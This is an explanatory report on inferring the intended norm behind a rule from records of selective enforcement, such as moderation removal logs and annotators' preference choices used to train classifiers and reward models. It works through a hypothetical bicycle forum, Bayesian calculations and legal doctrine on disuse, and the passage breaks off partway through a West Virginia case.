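# Inferring the intended norm from rules that are enforced selectively

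## Rules, norms, enforcement and labels

AI developers often teach a model what people allow by giving it a record of past decisions, such as which posts moderators deleted, which of two chatbot answers a paid rater preferred, or which comments a worker marked as abusive. This record shows how those people enforced a rule, but it may not show what the rule's makers wanted, because the enforcers may have missed violations, let some pass, used the rule as an excuse, or clicked without much thought. Inferring the intended norm means working back from the record to the standard the rule's makers had in mind. It doesn't settle whether a model should learn that standard or a different one.

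A hypothetical forum for bicycle repair has one rule, "No off-topic posts". Its founders wrote the rule so that someone with a broken gear shifter could find the answer without scrolling past chatter. Members joke anyway, and the volunteer moderators delete some of the jokes and leave others. The forum's software records every post, and whether a moderator removed it, in a removal log. After two years the founders give the log to a developer, who uses it to train a model to take over the moderating.

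A *rule* is a requirement stated in words, such as "No off-topic posts", a statute, or a line in a guideline for people who label data. A *norm* is a standard that people in a group use to guide and judge conduct, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes how people who adopt a norm use it both to guide their own behaviour and to judge other people's. Members of the bicycle forum may share a norm that jokes are fine once somebody has answered the question, although no page of the forum mentions it. The *intended norm* is the standard that those entitled to set a rule mean people to follow. The forum's founders mean members to keep each thread useful to someone looking for a repair.

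*Enforcement* is what moderators, officials or annotators do in response to conduct, including doing nothing. (An annotator is a person or model that labels data for training or testing another model.) A *sanction* is a penalty or mark of disapproval, such as a fine, a removed post or a low rating. Some sanctions never reach an official log. *WallStreetBets* (2021) describes a stock-trading forum on Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated forums called subreddits. When someone there posted racial slurs, other members answered with hostile comments, which a removal log would not record. *Discretion* is an enforcer's freedom to decide a case that the rules do not settle, or to choose whether to act when they do. A moderator of a bicycle forum uses discretion to decide whether a pun about chain grease is off-topic, or to leave up a joke that plainly is.

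With these terms in hand it is easy to construct posts on which the wording, the intention and the practice disagree.

| Post | Wording of the rule | Founders' intention | What the moderators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about slipping chains that buries the one useful reply about slipping chains | Allows it | Forbids it | Removed it |
| A notice that the forum will be offline on Sunday | Forbids it | Allows it | Removed it |
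| A football joke in the middle of a repair thread | Forbids it | Forbids it | Left it up |
| A question about brake pads that mentions a moderator | Allows it | Allows it | Removed it |

When the moderators handled the chain joke, they went against the rule's wording but served the founders' purpose. They followed the wording in the case of the offline notice, even though this went against the purpose. The wording and the purpose agree on the football joke and the brake-pad question, and the moderators went against both.

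Legal scholars describe part of this gap using Roscoe Pound's 1910 contrast between "law in books" and "law in action". The gap also appears in online forums. One WallStreetBets member said that he knew the rules only "vaguely", since the moderators let almost anything pass. The gap can be measured on Bluesky, a social media platform that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 posts to which Bluesky's moderation service had attached a harm label, and judged them again under the platform's own label definitions. They found 83.7% unsafe, so by their reading about one labelled post in six did not deserve its label. They also judged 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 34.6% unsafe. Three of the paper's authors did the judging, and software assigns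 most of Bluesky's label types. The figures therefore compare a mix of human and automated labelling with a few outsiders' reading of the definitions. They do not establish what Bluesky's policy-makers intended.

### What a label records

A *label* is a recorded judgment attached to an item. The bicycle forum's log uses two labels, "removed" and "kept". "Kept" covers jokes that a moderator read and approved, jokes that a moderator disliked but tolerated, and jokes that no moderator opened.

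When developers commission labels instead of collecting old decisions, the wording of the question can affect the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed 2,000 short forum texts to online workers. Some workers saw no rule and ticked which of three features a text had; the researchers counted any tick as a violation. Other workers read a comment policy banning the same three features and said whether the text broke it. Twenty workers judged each text under each condition. People were less willing to declare a violation than to tick the features that constitute one. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for forum texts and 15 to 20 points in parallel tests with school meals and pet dogs. In every setting, models trained on the feature labels flagged more violations than human judges did.

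So even a careful, fully staffed labelling exercise can produce two different models from the bicycle forum's one rule, depending on whether workers answer "Is this about bicycles?" or "Does this break the rule?" In other data sets, annotators are encouraged to give their own views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this descriptive annotation and likens the resulting labels to a very fine-grained survey of beliefs. Such labels are good evidence of what annotators think, but only indirect evidence of what a forum's founders meant.

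### From a removal log to a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. To train one on a removal log, a developer gives it the text of each post, and it estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that moderators removed that post. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to raise the estimate for removed posts and lower it for kept ones. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes 100 such classifiers, one per subreddit, each trained on the comments that its moderators had removed and an equal number of randomly chosen comments that they had not.

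Suppose the bicycle log contains 100 football jokes that the classifier cannot tell apart, and moderators removed 30 of them. The usual training penalty for each post is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the recorded outcome. If the classifier gives every joke the same probability p of removal, the total penalty is −30 ln(p) − 70 ln(1 − p). Training therefore moves p toward 0.3, where the total penalty is smallest. Under both the written rule and the founders' intention, all 100 jokes should have been removed. If the forum then has the classifier delete only posts that score above 0.5, every football joke stays up, even though moderators had removed 30% of them.

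How developers sample the log also affects the classifier's score. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained classifiers on equal numbers of removed and kept comments, although Reddit moderators typically remove only about 5% of comments. Balancing the data this way multiplies the odds of removal by 19, so a type of comment that moderators remove one time in twenty scores 0.5. The score therefore overstates the live removal rate, and it doesn't measure how bad a comment is.

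Still, classifiers trained on moderation logs predict removals well. Kim and colleagues' classifiers, each trained on a subreddit's own log, had an average F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the model caught. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when also given the official rules. This is partly because most removals concern things like insults and spam, which need no local rule. For the more specific rules, the researchers observe that one often cannot work out from the text what criteria moderators apply.

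The Bluesky experiment instead measured how well models matched annotators' fresh reading of the policy. There, adding detailed policy rules did help, raising models' F1 by up to 25%. On randomly drawn posts, the best model reached 0.60 from policy text and 0.59 from examples of earlier moderation decisions. The two studies used different platforms and models of different generations, so the comparison is loose. But it fits the expectation that written rules are a better guide to how careful readers understand a policy than to what moderators will do on a given day.

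### From choices to a reward model

Chatbots learn from human judgment through a longer process, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose one. A developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

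Say the bicycle forum wants a chatbot for repair questions, and its guideline for annotators reads "Stay on topic". Answer A explains how to adjust a brake. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds a joke about the rider's waistline. The standard way to turn choices between such answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly:

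P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training uses the same kind of penalty as before. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is about 1.70, and training sharply narrows the gap. Over many similar pairs, these adjustments cancel out when the predicted share of annotators choosing each answer matches the actual share. If three in four annotators choose the joking answer, its score ends up ln(3), or about 1.1 points, ahead, even if all of them would concede, when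 asked, that the guideline rules it out.

The scores cannot record that concession. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice between two outputs doesn't show the annotator's reasons or how he or she weighed competing principles. The paper calls the latitude left to annotators *alignment discretion*, and notes that a model can repeat one exercise of it across millions of conversations, whereas a judge's ruling spreads slowly and other courts can correct it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

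### How habits of enforcement enter the learned norm

Classifiers and reward models are trained to fit the recorded decisions, so they learn every pattern of enforcement they can detect as if it were part of the norm. More data of the same kind does not fix this. Suppose the bicycle moderators sleep at night and never catch up on old threads. Jokes posted at three in the morning are left up, and a model that sees posting times will score them as more acceptable than jokes posted at noon.

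For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 180,000 posts from r/Jokes and other humour forums as part of a larger collection of human judgments. Each post has a record of whether moderators removed it. Before measuring how well a model predicts the judgments, the researchers screen the features behind its predictions. One of their examples of a signal from outside the text is a post's time of day. This screening requires a view about which features could bear on a post's quality, and a removal log does not supply that view.

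Kim and colleagues looked for habits of this sort and found one involving the word "mod", short for moderator. They had language models write 50 comments that contained the word but no criticism, and ran them through 60 of their subreddit classifiers, 16 of which flagged all 50. Artificial sentences might have triggered the classifiers for some other reason, so the researchers also checked real comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod". That figure overstates the removal rate in live traffic, because half of the data set consists of removed comments. At Reddit's usual removal rate, 90% in the data corresponds to about a third in live traffic, which is still several times the normal rate. Some of these communities may want no talk about moderation. In others, the moderators may have been deleting complaints about themselves, and the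 classifiers trained on those removals then flagged innocent remarks too.

In r/Games, a forum about video games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" had unusually high removal scores, which Kim and colleagues attributed to strict enforcement against off-topic comments. A classifier that relies on place names will be more likely to score a comment about a game set in Utah as a violation, even if the comment is on topic.

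Sanctions often come without reasons, which makes them harder to learn from. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent placed among other agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm and answered everyone else with "No response." In one trial the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the other agents also happened to use a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's software described the norm as requiring all four. Agents designed to track who got sanctioned copied fewer of the irrelevant habits, though they still copied some. These agents inferred the norm from conversation transcripts and were not trained on a log, so the result is an analogy for the forum's classifier, but the confusion is of the same kind.

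On the bicycle forum, the log can differ from what the founders intended for several reasons. Moderators may miss a violation because none of them opened the thread. The rule may fall into disuse, with members breaking it daily and moderators no longer acting on it. A moderator may show leniency by sparing a newcomer's joke that she recognises as a violation. Another may act on a pretext, deleting a joke as off-topic because he has quarrelled with its author. Principles may conflict, as when a joke clutters the thread but comforts a member whose bicycle has just vanished, and the rule does not specify which matters more. Noise is variation that would not repeat if the same moderator judged the same joke again, such as a hasty removal at the end of a long evening. Disagreement is a stable difference between people, as when one moderator always counts puns as off-topic and another never does.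 *The Gray Area* (2026) examines such disagreement among Reddit moderators. Members may also flag a friend's good brake advice as off-topic in play, and a moderator may join in and remove it, which the log records like any other removal.

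## Why a record of enforcement does not determine the norm

Different causes can produce identical logs. Suppose the bicycle moderators remove 10% of jokes. Before a joke disappears, a moderator has to notice it and then decide to act against it, so the chance of a sanction is a product:

P(sanction) = P(noticed) × P(sanctioned given noticed)

The log gives only the product of the two factors. The first factor depends on circumstances such as how many moderators are awake and whether members report posts. The second depends on whether the joke violates the norm and on the moderators' habits, such as how often they show mercy or misjudge a post.

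At least two accounts of the forum yield a 10% removal rate. On the *mercy reading*, the norm forbids jokes, and moderators notice 20% of them, remove half of those and spare the rest. On the *mistake reading*, the norm allows jokes, but moderators notice 20% of them and remove half of those in error, perhaps taking the puns for spam. Either way, the removal rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A log with 100 removals among 1,000 jokes is equally probable under both readings, so a developer who thought mercy twice as likely as mistake before reading the log should still think so afterward. Data on a million more jokes would make the estimated rate more precise but wouldn't help the developer choose between the readings, because both imply 10%.

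Measuring the first factor separately doesn't determine the norm either. The forum's software could record which posts each moderator opened and confirm the figure of 20%. The developer would then know that moderators remove half of the jokes they see, but not whether they departed from the norm by removing those jokes or by leaving the others up.

### Violations without a label

Machine-learning researchers study a simpler version of this problem under the name positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe data sets in which some positive examples carry a label and everything else carries none. Medical records are like this: they list the diseases that doctors diagnosed, and a patient with no entry for diabetes may have diabetes that nobody has found. On the forum, violations are the positives and a removal is the label. For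 a post with features x,

P(removed given x) = e(x) × P(violation given x)

where e(x), the propensity score, is the chance that moderators remove a post with those features if it is a violation. If both factors can depend on x in any way at all, the data cannot separate them. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) points out that one can multiply one factor by a constant and divide the other by it, or even swap the two functions, without changing the fit. A joke that stayed up may be harmless, or it may be the sort of violation that moderators seldom remove.

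The usual solution is to assume something about e(x). The simplest assumption is that moderators remove the same share c of every kind of violation. A classifier trained on the log then ranks posts correctly, and dividing its scores by c turns them into probabilities of a violation. If moderators remove one violation in five, a type of post they remove 10% of the time has a 50% chance of being a violation. But the value of c has to come from outside the log. A weaker assumption is that e(x) can depend on only some of the features that matter to the norm, such as the length of the thread but not the wording of the post.

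Evidence from Reddit counts against a constant c. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, looked for comments in 97 large subreddits that broke widely shared norms, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry, and that moderators had left up. Classifiers tuned to miss almost nothing picked out candidates, and crowd workers checked a sample. They estimated that moderators had removed about one violating comment in twenty in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A model with a constant c may therefore underestimate how much these communities mind slurs. This is uncertain because the list of norms came from an earlier analysis of what moderators removed, and some subreddits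 openly permit things on it.

Positive-unlabelled learning also assumes that every labelled example is positive. For the forum, that means assuming every removed post was a violation, which rules out the possibility that a post was removed by mistake or on a pretext before anyone looks at the data.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that choosing the simplest account that fits the evidence does not work for inverse reinforcement learning, the closely related problem of working out what someone wants from what they do.

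Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a person's goals, even when the person acts perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that the best course of action stays the same if the reward for each step is adjusted according to the states it leaves and reaches, in a way that cancels out over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching the person in two sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity and fixes the rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption that the person acts well, and without it, even watching the person in many environments may not be enough to determine the rewards.

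They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The *reward function* R scores every action in every situation. The *planner* p is the person's decision procedure, including biases, and it turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows the whole policy, π. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

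Every reward function R then fits, because a planner that ignores R and outputs π is always possible. If a learner acts on the person's behalf without further assumptions, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst one available under some goal it cannot rule out.

Next they bring in simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get π by applying p to R, which takes only a few more symbols, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But short programs can also turn π into absurd pairs:

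- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner is simply "do π".
- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All of these are within a small constant of the minimum length. Any sensible pair of goals and planner also has a counterpart with both reversed, which describes someone who has the opposite goals but fails at them so consistently that the behaviour is identical. Reversing both adds very little code, so a preference for short programs cannot distinguish a kind person from a cruel one who always fails to be cruel and acts kindly instead.

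Armstrong and Mindermann label the last step a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. The conjecture is that the pair people would consider reasonable is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The policy includes the payments but does not identify any of them as mistakes. People from different cultures would judge differently which payments are mistakes, and so might one person on two occasions, so these judgments seem to add information that the policy lacks.

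The result also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could be written as a single character, making it much simpler than the absurd pairs. The proofs therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the absurd pairs take little code.

### From goals to norms

This report adapts Armstrong and Mindermann's framework to rules and moderators, which they do not discuss. A norm replaces the reward function, an enforcement habit replaces the planner, and the pattern of removals replaces the policy. A pair of norm and habit fits the moderation log if moderators with that habit, working under that norm, would produce the log. For example, the log might show that moderators leave up football jokes posted at three in the morning.

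| Norm | Enforcement habit | Verdict on the next such joke |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids exactly what moderators removed | Moderators never err | Allowed |
| The text, "No off-topic posts" | Moderators remove posts at random, at rates that match the log | Forbidden |
| Forbids nothing | Moderators remove some posts anyway | Allowed |
| Forbids exactly what moderators kept | Moderators always do the reverse of what the norm requires | Forbidden |
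| Threads should stay useful to someone with a repair | Moderators sleep at night, spare newcomers and sometimes misread posts | Forbidden if it gets in that person's way |

Developers who train a classifier on the log and treat its output as the norm have in effect adopted the top row. Whether the pair that combines the rule's text with random enforcement fits the log depends on what "random" means. If it means one removal rate for all posts, the pair is inconsistent with a log in which moderators remove spam more often than football jokes. If the rate can differ for every type of post, the pair fits any log, but specifying the rates then amounts to describing in full what the moderators did.

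The argument has four premises: the developer has only the decisions, any habit is possible, simplicity is the only other guide, and the reasonable pair is not the simplest. A critic can dispute the last. The founders' aim and a few facts about the moderators produced the log, and a true account of causes often compresses data well. "Keep threads useful, and nobody is awake from one to seven" is far shorter than a list of 10,000 decisions. To reproduce the log, each absurd pair would have to contain that compact account and add something to it, so it would be slightly longer. The critic can add that if the argument worked in general, it would also prevent us from inferring the laws of physics, since one can always treat the complete history of the universe as its own law.

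This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it helps the developer very little. The difference in length is only a few symbols, and the reversed twin remains possible. Brevity also doesn't separate the norm from the moderators' habits. "Moderators sleep from one to seven" and "jokes are fine from one to seven" are about equally long and predict the same log, but the developer needs to know which is true for the forum's new model.

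People do make such judgments, often quickly and with similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. An experiment in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) suggests how these assumptions work. Tan and Ong told 200 Americans short stories in which, for example, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker either asks the diner to return it or says nothing. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely once the diner had ignored it, but more likely if the onlooker then objected. They also considered what each character wanted, so an onlooker's silence could mean that no norm existed or that this onlooker didn't care about trays. A statistical model that included both norms and desires predicted their average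 judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.94. For a model with norms alone, the correlation was 0.38 in the tray story and 0.46 in one about littering. Many participants were sure that the norm existed before anyone in the story had done anything, so much of their confidence came from what they already believed.

A language model trained on human writing probably picks up many of the same assumptions. Its training data contthe many complaints about off-topic chatter and few defences of a norm that permits jokes only before dawn, so it can dismiss the reversed twin and the night-time exception much as a person would. This largely answers the practical worry for widely shared norms, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the extra assumptions come from outside the log. Treating text as evidence of norms also requires assuming that people who write "no jokes, please" usually mean it. Shared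 assumptions also don't settle local norms. For example, general knowledge of forums won't show whether the bicycle forum's founders would mind a pun about chain grease in a thread on that subject.

### When earlier decisions hide the outcome

The record can't show whether jokes that moderators removed at once would have derailed a thread. This limits a developer who tries to avoid the question of norms by looking at consequences, for example by reasoning that the founders wanted useful threads and training the model to remove the kinds of jokes that derailed them.

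This is the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of bail. When a judge refuses release, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. A model trained on the recorded outcomes learns how released defendants behave, which can differ from how all defendants would behave if released. The judge may also have reacted to something missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes both the predictions and the evaluations of them misleading.

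The record lacks outcomes only for the cases that people refused or removed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose data came from human loan officers. Where an AI system was stricter than the officers, the repayment records showed who was right. Where it would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The forum has the same problem. Suppose moderators removed 40 of 100 jokes, and a model would have kept 15 of those 40. If all 15 would have derailed their threads, the model makes 15 more errors on them than the moderators did. If none would have, it makes 15 fewer. The developer cannot narrow that range of 30 using the log, however precisely they measure everything else.

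When every moderator makes the same decision about a category of cases, the outcome is missing for the whole category. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose treating the human decision as the correct answer in such cases, on the grounds that experts who all agree are probably right. They tested this on the first report about each of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff learned whether a child later went into care only if they had chosen to investigate. The method made little difference on the real data, because there were few reports that staff were almost certain to reject. In a partly simulated version with many such reports, a model trained only on recorded outcomes did badly on them, and the usual test on recorded outcomes did not reveal the problem.

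Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice, and the data alone cannot show whether it does, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. If every moderator on a bicycle forum deletes complaints about moderators, the developer cannot tell from their unanimity whether the founders wanted those complaints deleted.

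### Learning from moderators who differ

Differences between decision-makers are more useful, provided that cases are assigned at random. A joke that a strict moderator removed might have gone to a lenient one and stayed up, so the lenient moderator's threads show what effects such jokes have. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) turns this idea into a method by treating the assignment of the decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome.

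Suppose the software sends each joke at random to Ana or Ben. Out of every 100 jokes, Ana keeps 50, and 10 of those derail their threads. Ben keeps 80, and 19 of those do. Ben's figures alone show that between 19% and 39% of all jokes would derail a thread if left up. The low end assumes that none of the 20 jokes he removed would have, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. Ben keeps 30 more jokes than Ana and gets 9 more derailments, so comparing the two gives a single estimate of 9/30, or 30%, for the derailment rate among the additional jokes.

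Both calculations require four conditions. Ana and Ben must differ in how often they keep jokes, or there is nothing to compare. Which of them gets a joke must be unrelated to any unrecorded quality of the joke. Each must affect the outcome only through the decision to keep or remove the joke. Every kind of joke must also have some chance of staying up. The single figure of 30% further requires that, among jokes with the same recorded features, the gap in leniency between Ana and Ben be unrelated to how likely a joke is to derail a thread. Chen and colleagues consider this condition often implausible. If Ben is more lenient only toward gentle in-jokes among regulars, the 30% applies to those jokes and understates the danger of the rest. Without this last condition, the calculations support only the range of 19% to 39%.

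The range may also work better than the single number. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known repayment, simulated ten loan officers, and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers would have refused. Classifiers trained on the ranges beat those trained on the single-number formula even when the extra condition held, perhaps because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a range can sometimes also justify a decision. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can find cases where a replacement algorithm is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

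Volunteer moderators rarely meet the conditions. They pick their own threads and work in their own time zones, and a moderator with a reputation for strictness may calm a thread just by appearing in it. Even a perfect experiment would only estimate how often jokes derail threads. To infer the intended norm from that estimate, the developer still has to assume that the founders meant to prevent derailed threads.

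### Evidence that can separate the readings

To tell mercy from mistake, the developer needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as moderators' stated reasons. "Off-topic, but I'll let it go" beside a joke that stayed up supports mercy, while "Sorry, thought this was spam" beside a removed one supports mistake. A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows why such notes can help when the decisions alone don't. Alice holds a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his manner, that he has the better hand. Her goals in the two cases are opposite and her move is the same, but she reached it by looking at different things. Similarly, one moderator may remove a joke after reading it and another after reading its author's name.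 Their notes help only if they are honest, and a moderator who uses the rule as a pretext for removing an author's joke will also write "off-topic".

On appeal, someone closer to the rule's source reviews the removal. Suppose the founders uphold 90% of removals that match their norm and 20% of those that don't. If they uphold the removal of a typical joke, the odds of mercy rise by a factor of 4.5, so a developer who began at even odds should now put the probability of mercy at about 82%. However, only people whose posts were removed can appeal, and those who thought the removal was fair seldom do. The founders could avoid this selection bias by ruling on a random sample of all posts, both kept and removed. Researchers who work with unreliable labels use the term *anchor points* for examples whose correct label is certain. With enough of them, the developer can measure the moderators' habits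 and correct for them in the rest of the log.

A second enforcer who judges the same posts independently also helps, as the crowd workers did for Park and colleagues, but two are not quite enough. Suppose some jokes violate the norm and others don't, but they all look alike to the developer. With one moderator, the log supplies one number, the removal rate, but there are three unknowns: the share of jokes that are violations, the moderator's removal rate for violations, and the removal rate for acceptable jokes. With two moderators who both judge every joke, the log supplies three independent numbers for five unknowns. With three moderators, it supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns. *InstanT* (2023) states the general theorem that three "informative" labels per item are necessary and sufficient. With two categories, a reviewer's labels are informative if they depend on the true category.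 *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops that condition and reaches a less optimistic count.

The calculation works only if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If all three spare regular members, it will treat "jokes by people who aren't regulars" as part of the norm. The calculation also sorts the jokes into two groups without establishing which group contains the violations, so the developer must assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong. This is a mild normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. Showing one moderator the same joke twice measures only how much of the variation is noise.

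The rule's history is evidence of what the founders meant by it. If they wrote "No off-topic posts" in the week after a run of jokes buried a warning about faulty brakes, that supports the mercy reading. The mistake reading gains support if nobody removed a joke for years and removals began when a new moderator joined. Old threads are weaker evidence of what the founders want now, since the founders may have come to like the jokes without changing the rule.

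## Rules that are widely broken and rarely enforced

The founders of a bicycle forum may come to like the jokes posted there and, without announcing it, stop asking the moderators to remove them. A developer would then find jokes in every thread and no removals, despite a rule against off-topic posts. The log would look the same if the moderators had given up because there were too many jokes to handle. How strongly an unpunished violation suggests that the act is permitted depends on how likely somebody would have been to punish it otherwise.

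### Four readings of silence

Suppose a park has a "No vehicles" sign, but 12 people cycle through the gate and no warden stops them. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Reading | What happened | Does the intended norm forbid bicycles? | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | No warden noticed the bicycles | Yes | A warden at the gate |
| Not worth acting on | A warden noticed, but thought a fine wasn't worth the argument | Yes | A rider who nearly hits a child |
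| Tolerated for now | The wardens have agreed to let bicycles through until further notice | Yes | A new head warden |
| Allowed | The park's managers never meant the sign to cover bicycles, or no longer do | No | A new rule |

A warden who lets a bicycle pass makes no record of having seen it, unlike a police officer who writes a ticket for less than the true speed. The park's records are therefore identical in all four cases.

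*Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) explains that Roman lawyers did not accept a long period without enforcement as proof that a statute had lapsed through disuse, or *desuetude*. The statute might have gone unenforced because hardly anyone had broken it, or because the emperor had spared a few offenders on their merits. A statute lapsed only if people had disregarded it so widely, and for so long, that ignoring it had become a custom.

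"Tolerated for now" is especially hard to tell from "allowed", because officials knowingly let the act pass in both cases. Looking only at prosecutions can make a tolerated act seem allowed, so one clue is whether officials still apply the rule in other ways. Since 2014, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the US Justice Department from obstructing state medical marijuana programmes. But when Johnson wrote in 2022, public housing agencies still had to refuse new benefits to marijuana users, and state-licensed sellers could not deduct their usual business expenses from their federal taxes. In Illinois, the last recorded successful prosecution for fornication was in 1916, but in 1979 the state's supreme court treated a mother's apparent violation of the fornication law as a reason for her to lose custody of her children.

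### How much 12 bicycles show

Someone who has read the sign and knows the park might start out 80% sure that the norm covers bicycles. Let s be the chance that a warden sanctions any given bicycle if it does. Assume that wardens never sanction a bicycle that the norm allows, and that each bicycle is a separate test. The chance that n covered bicycles all get through is then (1 − s)^n, and Bayes' rule gives

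P(covered given no sanctions) = 0.8 × (1 − s)^n / (0.8 × (1 − s)^n + 0.2)

An observer learns more from a lack of enforcement when violations are more likely to be seen and acted on. If s, the chance that wardens stop a bicycle the norm covers, is 0.3, 12 such bicycles would all get through only about 1.4% of the time. Seeing 12 get through therefore lowers the probability that the norm covers bicycles from 0.8 to about 0.05. If s is 0.03, all 12 would get through 69% of the time, and the probability falls only to about 0.74. With these laxer wardens, the observer would have to watch about 140 bicycles pass to learn as much as from 12 with the stricter ones.

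Rules often aren't enforced online. Park and colleagues estimated that one in twenty violations on Reddit in 2016 was removed. At that rate, a developer who was 80% sure that a norm prohibited some type of comment, and then saw 12 such comments stay up, should still be 68% sure.

The calculation also requires 12 separate tests. If all the bicycles came through on one Sunday when the only warden was ill, they count as little more than one test.

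In practice the observer seldom knows s. Suppose that, if the norm covers bicycles, s is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.03. After 12 quiet passes, the probability that the norm covers bicycles is about 0.59, while the probability that the wardens are lax (s = 0.03), given that bicycles are covered, has risen from 0.5 to 0.98. The observer has learned more about the wardens than about the norm. If there is also a 10% chance that nobody enforces the sign against bicycles at all, the probability of coverage can't fall below about 0.29 however many quiet passes the observer sees, because an unenforced ban and no ban both result in quiet passes every time.

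One way to estimate s is to watch how often wardens stop vehicles that the sign undoubtedly covers. If they stop three motorbikes in ten at the same gate, they are paying at least some attention. This figure is probably too high for bicycles, though, since a warden may notice a bicycle and decide that it isn't worth a fine. Watching the wardens themselves would help more. If one looks up, sees a bicycle and goes back to her newspaper, the observer can rule out "not seen".

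### A legal test for disuse

Courts face the observer's problem when someone accused under a neglected statute argues that everybody breaks it. Johnson reports that West Virginia is the only American jurisdiction that accepts this as a defence to a criminal charge. Neely (1992), writing for the state's highest court, set out the test in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*.

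In 1986 the owner of Kable Oil Company discovered that his manager had embezzled $200,000. A fuller audit raised the figure to $395,515. The two men were close, a trial would have embarrassed the company, and neither wanted a prosecution. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz Jr., drew up a confession and an agreement that the manager would sell his house and motorcycle to repay the money. In August 1987 Printz sent a "final demand" letter giving the manager a choice between a strict repayment plan and prosecution. The manager accepted the plan, but the talks collapsed after he hired a lawyer. The owner then reported him, and he pleaded guilty. The state bar's ethics committee wanted the court to reprimand Printz publicly for threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil matter.

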